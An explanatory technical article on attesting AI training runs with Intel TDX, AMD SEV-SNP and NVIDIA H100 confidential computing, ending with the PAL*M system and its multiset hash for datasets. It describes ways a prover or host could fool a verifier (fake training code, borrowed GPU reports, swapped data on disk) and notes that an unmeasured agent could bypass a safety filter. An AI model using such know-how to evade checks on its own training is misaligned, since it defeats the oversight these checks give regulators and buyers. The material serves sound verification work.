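# Hardware attestation of AI training runs on confidential GPUs

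## What a training attestation claims and what it rests on

Hardware attestation lets a computer give a remote party signed evidence of the software it is running. The processor signs a short report on the machine's software and settings with a secret key it holds. The remote party checks the signature against certificates from the processor's manufacturer. Cloud providers offer attestation to customers who want to run sensitive work on rented machines. Researchers have since applied it to AI training to tie a finished model to the process that made it.

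Training attestation is needed because a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training, is a file of numbers that does not show which code, settings or data produced it. Two developers could publish identical checkpoints with contradictory accounts of how they made them, and the files would be consistent with both accounts.

Red-team exercises, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, can find faults in a model, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that they cover only known patterns of threat. They cannot verify that fine-tuning followed the agreed procedure, or even that the model a company serves is the expected checkpoint. Repeating the whole training run would come closer to verifying this, but would take as much computation as the original. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes repeating only part of it. Software fingerprints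 the weights at every update during training, and a checker later re-runs a random sample of the steps. With this method, training a model of 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter an obfuscated program that ships with the system. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish by mathematics alone that a computation was correct, avoid that assumption, but the example the paper cites needs up to a second per update for a model of only 10 million parameters.

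Hardware attestation lets someone check a training run without repeating any of it, but the checker has to trust the company that made the chip.

### The claim in full

A training attestation, if everything about it holds, supports a sentence of this form:

> Program *P*, with configuration *C* and data *D*, ran in environment *E* and output the file with hash *H*.

*P* is the training code with its libraries. *C* is the settings, such as the learning rate, number of steps and random seed. *E* is the processor with its firmware and drivers, and the GPU if one was used. *H* is a short fingerprint of the checkpoint that anyone with the file can recompute.

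Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, give a version in symbols:

*M*<sub>tr</sub> = Train(*D*<sub>tr</sub>, *T*, *M*<sub>ar</sub>, *M*<sub>tok</sub>)

A training attestation claims that the trained model *M*<sub>tr</sub> is the result of running a training algorithm on a dataset, a training configuration, a model architecture and a tokenizer (which splits text into units the model can process). The evidence is a hash of each of these four inputs and of the output, plus the GPU's own report where there is one. The training algorithm has no hash of its own but is part of the virtual machine's software image, which the processor measures separately.

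Ordinary attestation does not support such a claim, because it shows only which code is present on a machine. A training record needs proof of execution, which shows that a particular function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) distinguishes between the two.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains how to link a signed hardware report to a program's input and output. Its method is meant to prove that a chatbot's reply passed through a published safety filter, but the same reasoning applies to training. The hardware identifies the program. The program's code, which is public, hashes its own input and output and sends the result to the hardware for signing. The signature shows that the prover, the party presenting the evidence,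 did not make up the report. The verifier, the party checking the evidence, can rely on the hashes exactly as far as it can rely on the code that computed them.

### Hashes, signatures and isolated machines

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same hash. A few dozen bytes can therefore identify a checkpoint of hundreds of gigabytes. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of software, firmware, configuration or data that a system records so that a verifier can compare it with an expected value. The measurement is useful only to a verifier who knows the expected value.

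A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain owner. Certificates form chains in which each key is used to sign the certificate for the next. The root certificate at the top has no key above it, so the verifier has to accept it for another reason, in this case that Intel or AMD publishes it.

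The signature is of little use if the machine's administrator can change the program after the hardware has measured it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) guards against this by using hardware to isolate an area of memory, so that the host's operating system and administrators cannot read or change it through software. Older TEEs held a single program, while a confidential VM is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, with an ordinary operating system and unmodified applications. A GPU is outside the TEE by default, as Red Hat notes, and must supply its own signed report before the confidential VM can rely on it.

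Remote attestation combines these parts over a network. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) provides the standard vocabulary. An attester produces evidence, a verifier appraises it against reference values, and a relying party acts on the result. An auditor of a training run may well be both the verifier and the relying party.

### One Intel TDX report, from launch to root certificate

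Intel calls its confidential VM a trust domain and the technology Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), whose design it described in a 2020 white paper. The hypervisor, the host software that creates and schedules virtual machines, still manages resources. The TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs in a protected mode of the processor, sits between the hypervisor and the trust domain.

At launch, the hypervisor supplies the memory pages that hold the new machine's first code and data. Because the trust domain must not rely on the hypervisor, the module accumulates a hash of these pages, and of facts about them, in a measurement register. Current documents call this register MRTD, and IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024) defines it as a 48-byte measurement of the initial contents. If the hypervisor substitutes a different page, the machine still works, but its measurement doesn't match the expected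 value.

When software inside the trust domain later requests a report, it supplies 64 bytes it chooses, called the report data. The hardware does not interpret them. They might hold a public key, a random number from the verifier, or a hash. A training program would use them for a hash that covers *C*, *D* and *H*. Only two 32-byte hashes fit, so a program with more to record can hash the whole list and publish the list with the report.

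The TDX module then invokes a processor instruction that assembles the report from the report data, the measurements, and the version numbers of the TDX components. The processor protects the report with a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key. The key belongs to that one machine, so only software on the same machine can have the code checked, and an outsider cannot yet verify the report.

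The quoting enclave converts the report into a quote that anyone can check. It is a small program that runs in an enclave of SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs. The trust domain hands its report to the hypervisor, which passes it to the quoting enclave. The enclave first has the processor check the report's authentication code, so the hypervisor can lose the report but can't alter it without being detected. If the check succeeds, the enclave signs the report with its attestation key to produce the quote.

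Because the quoting enclave generates its own attestation key, a second enclave, provided by Intel, certifies that key with a signing key specific to the device and to the version of its security components. Intel publishes certificates for these device keys, along with lists of the ones it has revoked. A verifier can therefore trace the quote through the attestation key and the device key to Intel's root.

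Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for operators, lists the main checks for the recipient of a quote. The signature must lead back to Intel, which shows that a genuine Intel processor produced the quote. The components of the trusted computing base (all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the attestation to be true) must be at an acceptable version. The measurements and the report data must match expected values. The signature and version numbers establish most of *E*, but everything about *P*, *C*, *D* and *H* has to come from the measurements and the report data.

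AMD's counterpart, SEV-SNP, takes fewer steps. According to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, a separate microcontroller on the chip hashes the initial code and data, typically a virtual BIOS. On request, it produces a report containing that measurement, the firmware versions and 64 bytes of data from the guest. The processor signs the report with a key unique to the chip and derived from its current firmware version, so no local report needs converting. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* says the certificate chain runs from that key through an intermediate AMD certificate to AMD's root. Amazon's shared machines use a different signing key, according to AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*, but the chain still ends at AMD.

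### Freshness, and what happens after launch

A prover could keep an old quote and present it again after changing the software. The usual defence is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifier sends and the prover must return inside the signed report. Birkholz and colleagues reason that a report containing the nonce was signed after the verifier generated that number. This works only if the nonce comes from the verifier. The sample commands in Intel's *Trust Domain at Runtime* fill the report data with random bytes generated inside the trust domain, which is fine for a demonstration but would give an outsider no evidence of when the report was signed.

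Even a proper nonce dates only the signature. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a report may be much older than its signature, and that a nonce does not reveal the gap. For example, a training program could finish a checkpoint in March, keep the hash in protected memory, and have the hardware sign it in June against a June nonce, producing a fresh quote for training that ended three months earlier. A verifier who cares about the start date could issue another nonce before the run, provided the measured program records it at the start.

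The launch measurement has the opposite limit, because it covers only the launch. The initial pages of a confidential VM often hold little more than virtual firmware. The kernel, the Python libraries, the training script and the dataset may all be loaded afterwards, in which case MRTD is the same whatever they contain. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) appropriately describes a successful check as evidence that the system "was launched with the approved software state in a genuine TEE".

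Software that the hardware has already measured must therefore record what comes next. TDX provides four runtime registers for the purpose. Software cannot set them to a value of its choice. It can only extend them:

*R*<sub>new</sub> = SHA-384(*R*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the new measurement, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 48-byte output. Each value depends on every earlier one, so later code cannot erase an entry. The firmware can record the kernel before starting it, and the kernel or its tools can record the training program. The training program can then record its configuration and data, either as another measurement or in the report data.

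This only works if each layer measures or restricts the code it runs. If a measured image accepts remote logins, or downloads and runs whatever script is at a certain address, the registers will still hold the expected values even when unmeasured code does the training. Jin and colleagues raise the same danger for their safety filter, which an unmeasured chatbot agent could bypass if it could run commands inside the enclave. They suggest restricting the late-loaded part to text that cannot execute. A training script has to execute, so the image would need to hash it first and then either record the hash or reject any script not on an approved list.

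Verification caught every case of simpler tampering that Jin and colleagues tried. They changed a line of the filter's code in ten trials, a random byte of the attestation document in a hundred, and the chatbot's response in another hundred. They ran the trials on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where the verifier trusts AWS and its hypervisor to measure the code and protect the keys. No trial involved interference with hardware.

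### The host as adversary and the prover as adversary

Chipmakers designed confidential VMs for a cloud customer who writes the software, owns the data, rents the machine, and fears that the host might look inside the VM or tamper with it. Intel's diagram of trust boundaries for TDX closely fits this case. It marks the platform's administrator, the hypervisor, the BIOS and attached devices as untrusted, and the processor, the TDX module and the quoting enclave as trusted. The customer knows what the software is meant to do, and attestation shows that the host launched that software.

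An outside verifier of a training run, such as a regulator or a business buying the model, must instead guard against the prover, who wrote the training code, chose the data and may own the machine. The quote is the same, but it has to withstand attacks from inside the trust domain as well as from outside it.

A hash of the training code identifies the code but doesn't show that it trains a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a prover who submits "training" code that performs no training. Instead, it overwrites the weights with precomputed values that the prover has hidden in the supposed data. Every hash in the resulting report would be correct, since *P* did run on *D* and output *H*. Someone therefore has to read the code to find out what it does.

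The prover's possession of the hardware is a harder problem. A cloud customer may reasonably assume that a large provider will not attach probes to its own servers, but a verifier cannot assume this of a prover with a motive to tamper. Intel's white paper claims protection against some physical attacks, such as reading memory chips after a shutdown, but explicitly not against the replay of old memory contents by someone with physical access. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model, but researchers have shown with the TEE.fail attack that a machine's owner can forge attestations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considered using TEEs to match a model's hash across training, evaluation and deployment, and estimated that the technique was one to four years away. It left open whether TEEs with existing AI chips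 could be secure enough or whether new chips would be needed.

An honest prover can also train a dangerous model. An attested run that fine-tuned a model to help people write malware would correctly pass every check, because the record would be true. Jin and colleagues make the same point about their filters, warning developers not to advertise proof that a filter ran as proof of safety. In their tests, the content filter caught 54 percent of the unsafe examples, and an attestation would have been just as valid for the ones it missed.

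## How an NVIDIA H100 reports its state and how the report is checked

Most of the computation in a training run happens on GPUs, which an Intel or AMD report does not cover. NVIDIA's H100, from its Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode. The mode works only with a confidential VM. The host assigns the GPU to the VM, and NVIDIA's driver runs inside the VM's protected memory.

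NVIDIA documents the mechanism only in outline. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by instrumenting the open-source parts of the driver, intercepting calls from the closed parts and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. Some details are still guesswork. For example, an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents differ on which of two security processors on the chip produces the report. The answer doesn't affect security, because a verifier has to trust both processors anyway.

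### From a fused key to a signed report

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key, called the Device Identity Key, into fuses on each GPU. The key cannot be changed, and according to NVIDIA, no software, firmware or host system ever has access to it.

The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives at startup from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. It then uses the Device Identity Key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. If the firmware measured at this stage changed, the attestation key would also change and the old certificate would no longer match it. The GPU also rejects firmware without a valid NVIDIA signature, but a remote party cannot learn from that check which signed version is running.

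The driver and the GPU then set up a session using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard protocol that lets a computer authenticate a device, agree on keys with it and request its measurements. They negotiate a master secret and derive 44 keys from it: six for the GPU's control processor, six for a security processor, and 32 for the engines that copy data. These keys protect traffic on PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU, which the host can observe and interfere with.

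To request a report, the verifier supplies a nonce, which the driver passes to the GPU. The GPU signs its measurements and the nonce with the attestation key and returns them, as *EnclaveX* (2026) also describes. The measurements are in 64 numbered records, each with a hash, its size and the type of measurement. Another block gives the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board.

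A chain of five certificates connects the signature to NVIDIA. The first certificate covers the attestation key, and the second covers the Device Identity Key. The next three, going up the chain, are a provisioner certificate, a certificate for the GPU model, and NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU supplies the first two certificates, and the driver supplies the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier discards the driver's copy and uses its own.

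The nonce is the only value in the GPU's report that the requester can choose freely. The report has no counterpart to the report data in a TDX quote. A training program could put the hash of a checkpoint in the nonce, but the GPU would sign any value of the right length, whether or not it had computed the checkpoint.

### What the records cover and omit

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service lists the measured components:

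- the fixed hardware configuration
- firmware and VBIOS
- the state of the hardware after initialisation
- runtime states and configurations of the GPU
- microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU
- signed proprietary data used in attestation

If the records match, a verifier can conclude that the GPU is running firmware NVIDIA recognises. Both *EnclaveX* and *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential clusters, state that the report also confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode.

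The list includes an item about runtime states but no process, container, training code, dataset or weights. A GPU that trains a model and one that serves a chatbot should therefore produce matching records if their firmware and settings are the same. Of the full claim, the report covers the GPU's part of *E* and none of *P*, *C*, *D* or *H*.

The records also omit the kernel driver, even though NVIDIA calls some of them "driver" measurements. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver. The reply explains that these measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. The driver is part of the VM's software, so the evidence for it has to come from the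 processor's side. A verifier that overlooks this leaves a serious gap, because the driver negotiates the keys that protect all the GPU's traffic.

Confirming that a GPU is in confidential mode is useful only to the extent that the mode works. The mode blocks the host from a protected region of GPU memory and from nearly all of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register locations on an H100 in this mode, and only 1,042 returned a value other than zero or an error. NVIDIA has not published what those registers do.

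Gu and colleagues also found a weakness in the commands that the driver sends to the GPU's control processor. The contents are encrypted, but the markers showing which command comes next are not, so a malicious host could reorder, repeat or omit commands. They reported this to NVIDIA and call it a possible partial loss of integrity, but do not present it as a working attack on a computation. The weakness matters here because a training record depends on the GPU having carried out the program as written.

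### How a verifier appraises the report

The verifier first checks the signatures in the certificate chain and uses NVIDIA's Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service to check that none of the certificates has been revoked. If these checks pass, it checks the signature on the report and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.

The verifier then needs expected values for the records. NVIDIA publishes these in reference integrity manifests (RIMs), signed files that list the measurements genuine firmware should produce. Each driver build and each VBIOS build has its own RIM, which the verifier looks up using the versions in the report. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* gives the naming pattern for a driver RIM as the GPU product followed by the driver version.

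Each RIM has its own signature and certificate chain, and the verifier checks both, again using its own copy of the root. It combines the expected values from the two files and compares the report's measurements with them. The two files must not both contain an active value for the same record number. If any measurement does not match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

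The report determines which RIMs apply, so an old driver is compared with an old RIM and can pass unless NVIDIA has revoked the certificate behind that RIM. A pass therefore does not mean that the firmware is recent. A verifier who wants to exclude old versions needs its own policy to do so. One of Intel's sample policies, for example, accepts only a named driver version.

NVIDIA marks the RIM certificates for pre-release drivers as on hold, a form of revocation. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, its online verification service accepted such certificates until December 2024. It now rejects them unless the requester asks for an exception. The requester may be the prover, so an outside verifier should also check the result for the warning that a held certificate produces.

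### Three routes to a verdict

The simplest way to check the evidence is to use the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which opened in July 2023 with support for the H100. Software in the VM collects the evidence and sends it to NRAS, which checks it and returns a signed Entity Attestation Token, a standard format for signed statements about a device. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS says that the service runs in an attested enclave. The title of NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* shows that the company prefers this method.

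A local verifier makes the same comparisons on a machine that the user controls. It still downloads RIMs and revocation data from NVIDIA, but the user doesn't have to trust NRAS to report the result correctly. If the local verifier runs inside the prover's VM, its result is only as reliable as the VM's software. An outside verifier can check that the VM's measurements include an unmodified local verifier, or obtain the signed GPU report and appraise it independently.

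The third route is Intel Trust Authority, an online service that, according to Intel (2026), attests a CPU and up to eight GPUs together. Intel checks the TDX quote itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. When NRAS returns a token, Intel verifies the token's certificate and copies the claims into a new token that Intel signs. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no token. A local option removes the call to NRAS but still depends on NVIDIA for RIMs and certificate status.

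Intel's signature therefore adds no independent check of the GPU. Neither does Trustee, Red Hat's attestation software, which in its strict configuration passes GPU evidence to NRAS and requires no GPU reference values of its own.

On all three routes, NVIDIA manufactures the GPU, certifies its key, writes the firmware, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. With NRAS, NVIDIA is also the verifier, and local verification removes only that role. An outsider can rebuild an open-source VM image to work out what its measurement should be, but the GPU's firmware is closed. The developer in the forum thread asked whether anyone could reproduce the GPU measurements independently, and the reply didn't answer the question. A match with a RIM shows that NVIDIA recognises the firmware, but not that anyone outside NVIDIA has examined it.

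Using the online services also reduces a developer's privacy, because NVIDIA collects the requester's IP address and the certificates that identify each GPU.

### What the token contains

Intel's documentation includes a sample token for a machine with Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. The GPU part, shortened, looks like this:

```json
"nvgpu": {
  "x-nvidia-overall-att-result": true,
  "claim_details": {
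    "GPU-0": {
      "hwmodel": "GB100",
      "ueid": "8372...1204",
      "eat_nonce": "dfd2...5949",
      "x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match": true,
      "x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified": true,
      "x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match": true,
      "x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version": "590.48.01",
      "x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-signature-verified": true,
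      "x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version": "97.00.D9.00.35",
      "x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-signature-verified": true,
      "measres": "success",
      "secboot": true,
      "dbgstat": "disabled"
    }
  }
}
```

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines the fields. In plain language, they mean:

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `overall-att-result` | Whether attestation succeeded for all the GPUs in the request |
| `hwmodel`, `ueid` | The GPU's model and its individual identifier |
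| `eat_nonce`, `nonce-match` | The nonce, and whether the report contains the one sent to the GPU |
| `report-signature-verified` | Whether the signature on the GPU's report is valid |
| `fwid-match` | Whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report |
| `driver-version`, `vbios-version` | The versions that determine which RIMs apply |
| `rim-signature-verified` | Whether the signature on each RIM is valid |
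| `measres` | Whether the measurements match the RIMs |
| `secboot`, `dbgstat` | Whether secure boot is on, and whether debugging facilities are off |

The full token also includes the results of the certificate and revocation checks. When there are several GPUs, the separate entries help locate a fault. In another of Intel's samples, the overall result is false because one GPU failed the comparison with its RIMs, although another GPU passed.

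An overall result of true applies only to the GPUs. In Intel's sample composite token, that result appears alongside a TDX section that has the status "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories. The recipient therefore needs a policy for both the GPU and TDX results. The recipient also needs to keep more than the token, which in the sample expires five minutes after Intel issues it.

The token has no separate claim for confidential mode, so a recipient has to establish the mode from the comparison of measurements. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, would make the mode explicit. It proposes a claim that gives the purpose of each GPU report, so that nobody can present a report made for routine infrastructure checks as evidence of a confidential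 session.

Under their draft, the token would also list the components for which the verifier found no reference value. In the draft's example token, that list includes the GPU's fuses and some of its microcode, but the overall status is still favourable, so a recipient who reads only the status would not know that the verifier lacked reference values for these components.

### Which VM is using the GPU

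A GPU report identifies a GPU but not the confidential VM that uses it. A prover could therefore train a model on an ordinary GPU, send the verifier's nonce to a genuine H100 elsewhere, and return the H100's report. The signature, nonce and measurements would all be correct. TEE.fail demonstrates an attack that uses a borrowed GPU report in this way.

Putting CPU and GPU evidence in one token does not prove that both came from the same machine, because Intel's client collects the two pieces independently. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) embeds the GPU report in the TDX quote's report data, although in practice only a hash of the report would fit. The prover could not then swap in a different GPU report after the processor had signed the quote, but software in the VM could still embed a report from a GPU in another building.

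The verifier needs evidence that the software in the VM checked the GPU it was going to use. Chantasantitam and colleagues require the confidential VM to obtain an attestation token from its assigned GPU for this reason. A full procedure could work as follows:

1. The VM image contains the driver, the software that checks the GPU and the program that starts training. The processor's measurements cover all of them.
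2. The driver negotiates session keys with whichever GPU the host has attached.
3. The checking software generates a fresh nonce, requests a report from that GPU and appraises it.
4. If the report passes, the software allows training to start. Otherwise it stops.
5. The software records the GPU's identity and a hash of its report, and includes them in the data that the processor signs.

A verifier who recognises the VM's measurements knows that the VM ran this software, and can read the code to confirm that training could not have started without a valid GPU report. The GPU evidence therefore depends on the CPU evidence, so *C8s* treats the CPU as the trust anchor. The procedure fails if the driver can take the report from one GPU and send the work to another, so the report and the session keys must belong to the same GPU. Remote logins to the VM would also defeat the procedure.

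Sources disagree about whether the GPU itself enforces the attestation check. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. Gu and colleagues traced the startup of an H100, which is older than Blackwell. They found that the driver negotiates the keys early in that process, and that the user may switch the GPU to its ready state after a successful check. If they are right, the H100 does not require an outside verifier's approval, so the software in the VM must block training on an unchecked GPU.

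A check at startup may not be enough for a run that lasts weeks. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, but Gu and colleagues' threat model includes a host that replaces one GPU with another. Kostal and colleagues assume that the set of GPUs never changes after setup and require operators to block any addition. A training system that allows replacements would have to repeat the check whenever the driver opens a new session.

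Their draft also includes an optional claim for whether all the components in a token are provably bound to one another, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". The draft doesn't prescribe how a verifier should determine this, so a recipient who sees "true" still has to find out what the issuer checked.

### Blackwell and later GPUs

The appraisal steps are largely the same for Blackwell. NRAS has supported Blackwell since January 2025, and Intel's sample token uses the same claims for it as for Hopper. NVIDIA's definition of the architecture check mentions only Hopper and the earlier Ampere, but a Blackwell GPU passes the check in Intel's sample, so the definition is probably out of date.

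The larger changes are in what confidential mode protects. NVIDIA says its B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs and encrypt the links between them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted and that Blackwell's B100 encrypts its memory, but the B100 could not be tested for the paper because no cloud provider offered it in confidential mode.

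Red Hat names Rubin as the next generation with confidential computing, without describing how its attestation will differ.

Trusted I/O could eventually strengthen the link between the GPU and the VM. On current systems, the GPU cannot access the VM's private memory, so all data passes through a shared buffer in encrypted or signed form. With Trusted I/O, a trusted component on the processor's side would check the GPU's identity and measurements and pass the evidence to the VM, which would make the final decision to accept or reject the GPU. An accepted GPU could then access the VM's private memory directly. On Intel machines, the TDX module would control that access, so the processor's trusted software would track which GPU belonged to which VM.

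Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell to introduce the feature. But according to the release notes they cite for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, both Hopper and Blackwell still used the shared buffer. Linux 6.19 added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, with the rest planned for later releases.

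## PAL*M, a training run attested on Intel TDX and an H100

The CPU and GPU reports identify a machine and its software, so a program inside the confidential VM has to supply everything about the training itself. PAL\*M, which Chantasantitam and colleagues first published in January 2026, is such a program. It trains or fine-tunes a language model in a TDX trust domain with an H100 attached, hashes the inputs and the finished model, and has the processor sign the results.

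PAL\*M performs property attestation, which lets a verifier check whether a particular statement is true, for example that training on a certain dataset produced a certain model. Ordinary attestation instead compares a machine's measurements with one expected configuration. In PAL\*M, the verifier may not be allowed to see the dataset, so it gets the dataset's expected hash from an authority it trusts, such as the organisation that maintains the data.

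The same research group had already built a system of this kind for small classifiers. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) runs a Python script inside an SGX enclave. The script hashes each input file as it copies it into the enclave's memory, then trains the model, hashes it, and writes a short record of the hashes. A hash of that record goes into the SGX report's field for user data, and Intel's standard process turns the report into a quote.

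Laminator added at most 0.32 percent to training time, for a model with 12,290 parameters that took 11 seconds to train on the smallest of three datasets. On the two larger datasets it added 0.01 percent or less. In an earlier poster, *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues trained an image classifier for 514 seconds and produced the attestation in about 5 milliseconds. Training itself was slow because SGX has no access to a protected GPU. A text classifier with about 2 million parameters took 59 hours to train on the CPU. Laminator also needed its data in protected memory, which is impractical for the largest text datasets.

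### From request to quote

Before PAL\*M can accept a request, the host launches the trust domain from a PAL\*M image and the TDX module measures it. An initiator, who might be a customer or the developer, then starts the run:

1. The initiator sends the name of an operation, a challenge and the inputs. For large inputs, it can send an address to download them from, or name a dataset the prover already has.
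2. The host saves the inputs to its disk.
3. The trust domain reads the inputs into protected memory and measures them there.
4. It trains the model on the GPU and obtains an attestation token for that GPU.
5. It hashes the finished model.
6. It supplies the challenge and the measurements as report data, and the TDX module produces a report.
7. The host takes the report to the quoting enclave, which checks it and signs a quote.
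8. The initiator receives the quote, along with the model if it is not confidential, and passes them to anyone who wants to verify the run.

The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then the measurements of the trust domain, the TDX module and the GPU, and finally the hashes of the inputs and output. If it has the checkpoint, it can hash the file and compare the result with the hash in the quote. Verifiers take no part in the run, so any number of them can check the same quote later. The protocol produces one quote at the end, so a run that saves many checkpoints would need a way to sign each of them.

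Step 6 omits how the prototype fits its measurements into the 64-byte report data field, which anyone rebuilding the system would need to know. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe the report data as the challenge concatenated with the input and output measurements, and their formal model adds a hash of the operation. With SHA-256, hashes of the four training inputs and the model would take 160 bytes, and the special dataset hash described below takes 256 bytes on its own. The prototype must therefore compress the list somehow, but the researchers do not explain the method and promise the code only after peer review. The obvious solution is to follow Laminator and hash the whole list, sign that hash, and send the list with the quote. A verifier would recompute the hash of the list before relying on anything in it.

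The challenge also gives weaker assurance than a nonce from the verifier would. Because the verifier is absent during training, PAL*M recommends deriving the challenge from a timestamp. An initiator who cooperates with the prover can choose any time, so the timestamp is only as reliable as the initiator. For single answers from a model, PAL*M recommends nonces that the verifier publishes with an expiry time, to stop a prover from repeating a query until it gets a favourable answer. Training has the same problem, since a prover could train ten models and present the attestation for the best one.

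Somebody must also tell the verifier which image to expect. PAL*M names Intel and NVIDIA as sources of reference values, but Intel cannot be expected to know the correct measurement of another organisation's training software. Laminator handles this better by having an endorser certify which statements an enclave with a given measurement may make, so that a program written to measure accuracy, for example, cannot issue a proof of training. In the prototype, Duddu and colleagues hard-coded the list of permitted statements into the verifier.

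### Why PAL\*M measures data as it reads it

When a dataset fits in protected memory, PAL\*M measures it in the simplest way, by loading all of it there, hashing it once and training from that copy. The host cannot alter the copy, so the hash stays accurate throughout the run.

Many datasets do not fit in memory. The Pile, a collection of text for training language models, is over 800 GB. Hugging Face's data library, which PAL\*M uses, therefore memory-maps datasets by default. The file stays on disk, and the operating system fetches each part when the program reads it.

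The host controls the disk and may be dishonest. If a program hashed the whole file at the start and read it again during training, the host could supply the genuine file for hashing and an altered one for training. The quote would be valid, but its dataset hash would not match the text used for training. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that Atlas, another system for recording a model's history, is vulnerable to it because it hashes whole files.

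PAL\*M avoids the attack by measuring each record after it reaches protected memory and training on that same copy. The host can still send a false record, but the measurement will include it.

Training programs usually shuffle their data, so an ordinary hash of the records in the order they arrive would differ with every shuffle and would not match a hash published for the dataset. PAL\*M therefore needs a hash that depends on which records the program read but not on their order.

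### The multiset hash

A multiset is a collection in which order does not matter but repetition does. Clarke and colleagues introduced hashes for such collections in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and their Application* (2003), originally to check whether an untrusted memory had returned the right contents. PAL\*M uses the multiplicative version:

MSH(*M*) = ∏ *h*(*b*)<sup>*M*<sub>b</sub></sup> in GF(*q*)

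Here *M* is the multiset, *b* is a distinct item in it, and *M*<sub>b</sub> is the number of times that item occurs. The function *h* turns each item into a number. GF(*q*) means multiplication is modulo a prime *q*, so after each step the program divides by *q* and keeps only the remainder. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the shuffle doesn't change the result. The program only has to store the running product, however large the dataset is.

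A toy example with *q* = 101 shows how this works. The dataset has three records, A, B and C. PAL\*M joins each record to its index, its position in the dataset, before hashing it. Suppose the results are:

- *h*(1, A) = 17
- *h*(2, B) = 45
- *h*(3, C) = 62

The product is 17 × 45 × 62 = 47,430, which leaves a remainder of 61 when divided by 101. If the program reads the records in the order 3, 1, 2, the result is still 61. If it reads record 1 twice and never reads record 3, the product is 17² × 45 = 13,005, which leaves a remainder of 77, so the verifier can tell that something is wrong.

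The index also protects against reordering. Suppose the program asks the disk for record 2 and the host returns C, then asks for record 3 and the host returns B. Without indexes, the program would still multiply the hashes of A, B and C and get the same result, so the host could choose the order in which the model saw the data, which might be enough to bias it. With indexes, the program hashes (2, C) and (3, B) instead of (2, B) and (3, C). If the new hashes are 29 and 83, the product is 17 × 29 × 83 = 40,919, which leaves a remainder of 14 instead of 61.

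Chantasantitam and colleagues turn this into a short proof. The genuine dataset contains exactly one record for each index, so if the host supplies a wrong record for any index, the multiset that the program measures must differ from the genuine one. If the two different multisets still have the same hash, the host has found a collision. Fooling the program is therefore at least as hard as finding a collision.

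With a prime of 101, anyone could find a collision in seconds. The prototype uses a prime of 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits. *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and their Application* bases the security of the multiplicative version on the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently for suitable primes of this size. The argument treats *h* as a random function whose outputs cover the whole range of numbers below *q*. PAL\*M builds *h* from SHA-256, which outputs only 256 bits, so the code has to spread that output over a much larger range, and a reviewer should look closely at how it does this.

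The method also requires the program to read every record exactly once. A run that stopped halfway would produce a hash of only the records it had read, which would not match any published value. For partial access, PAL*M suggests a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets a program check individual records against a single hash at the top. The work per lookup then grows in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset's size.

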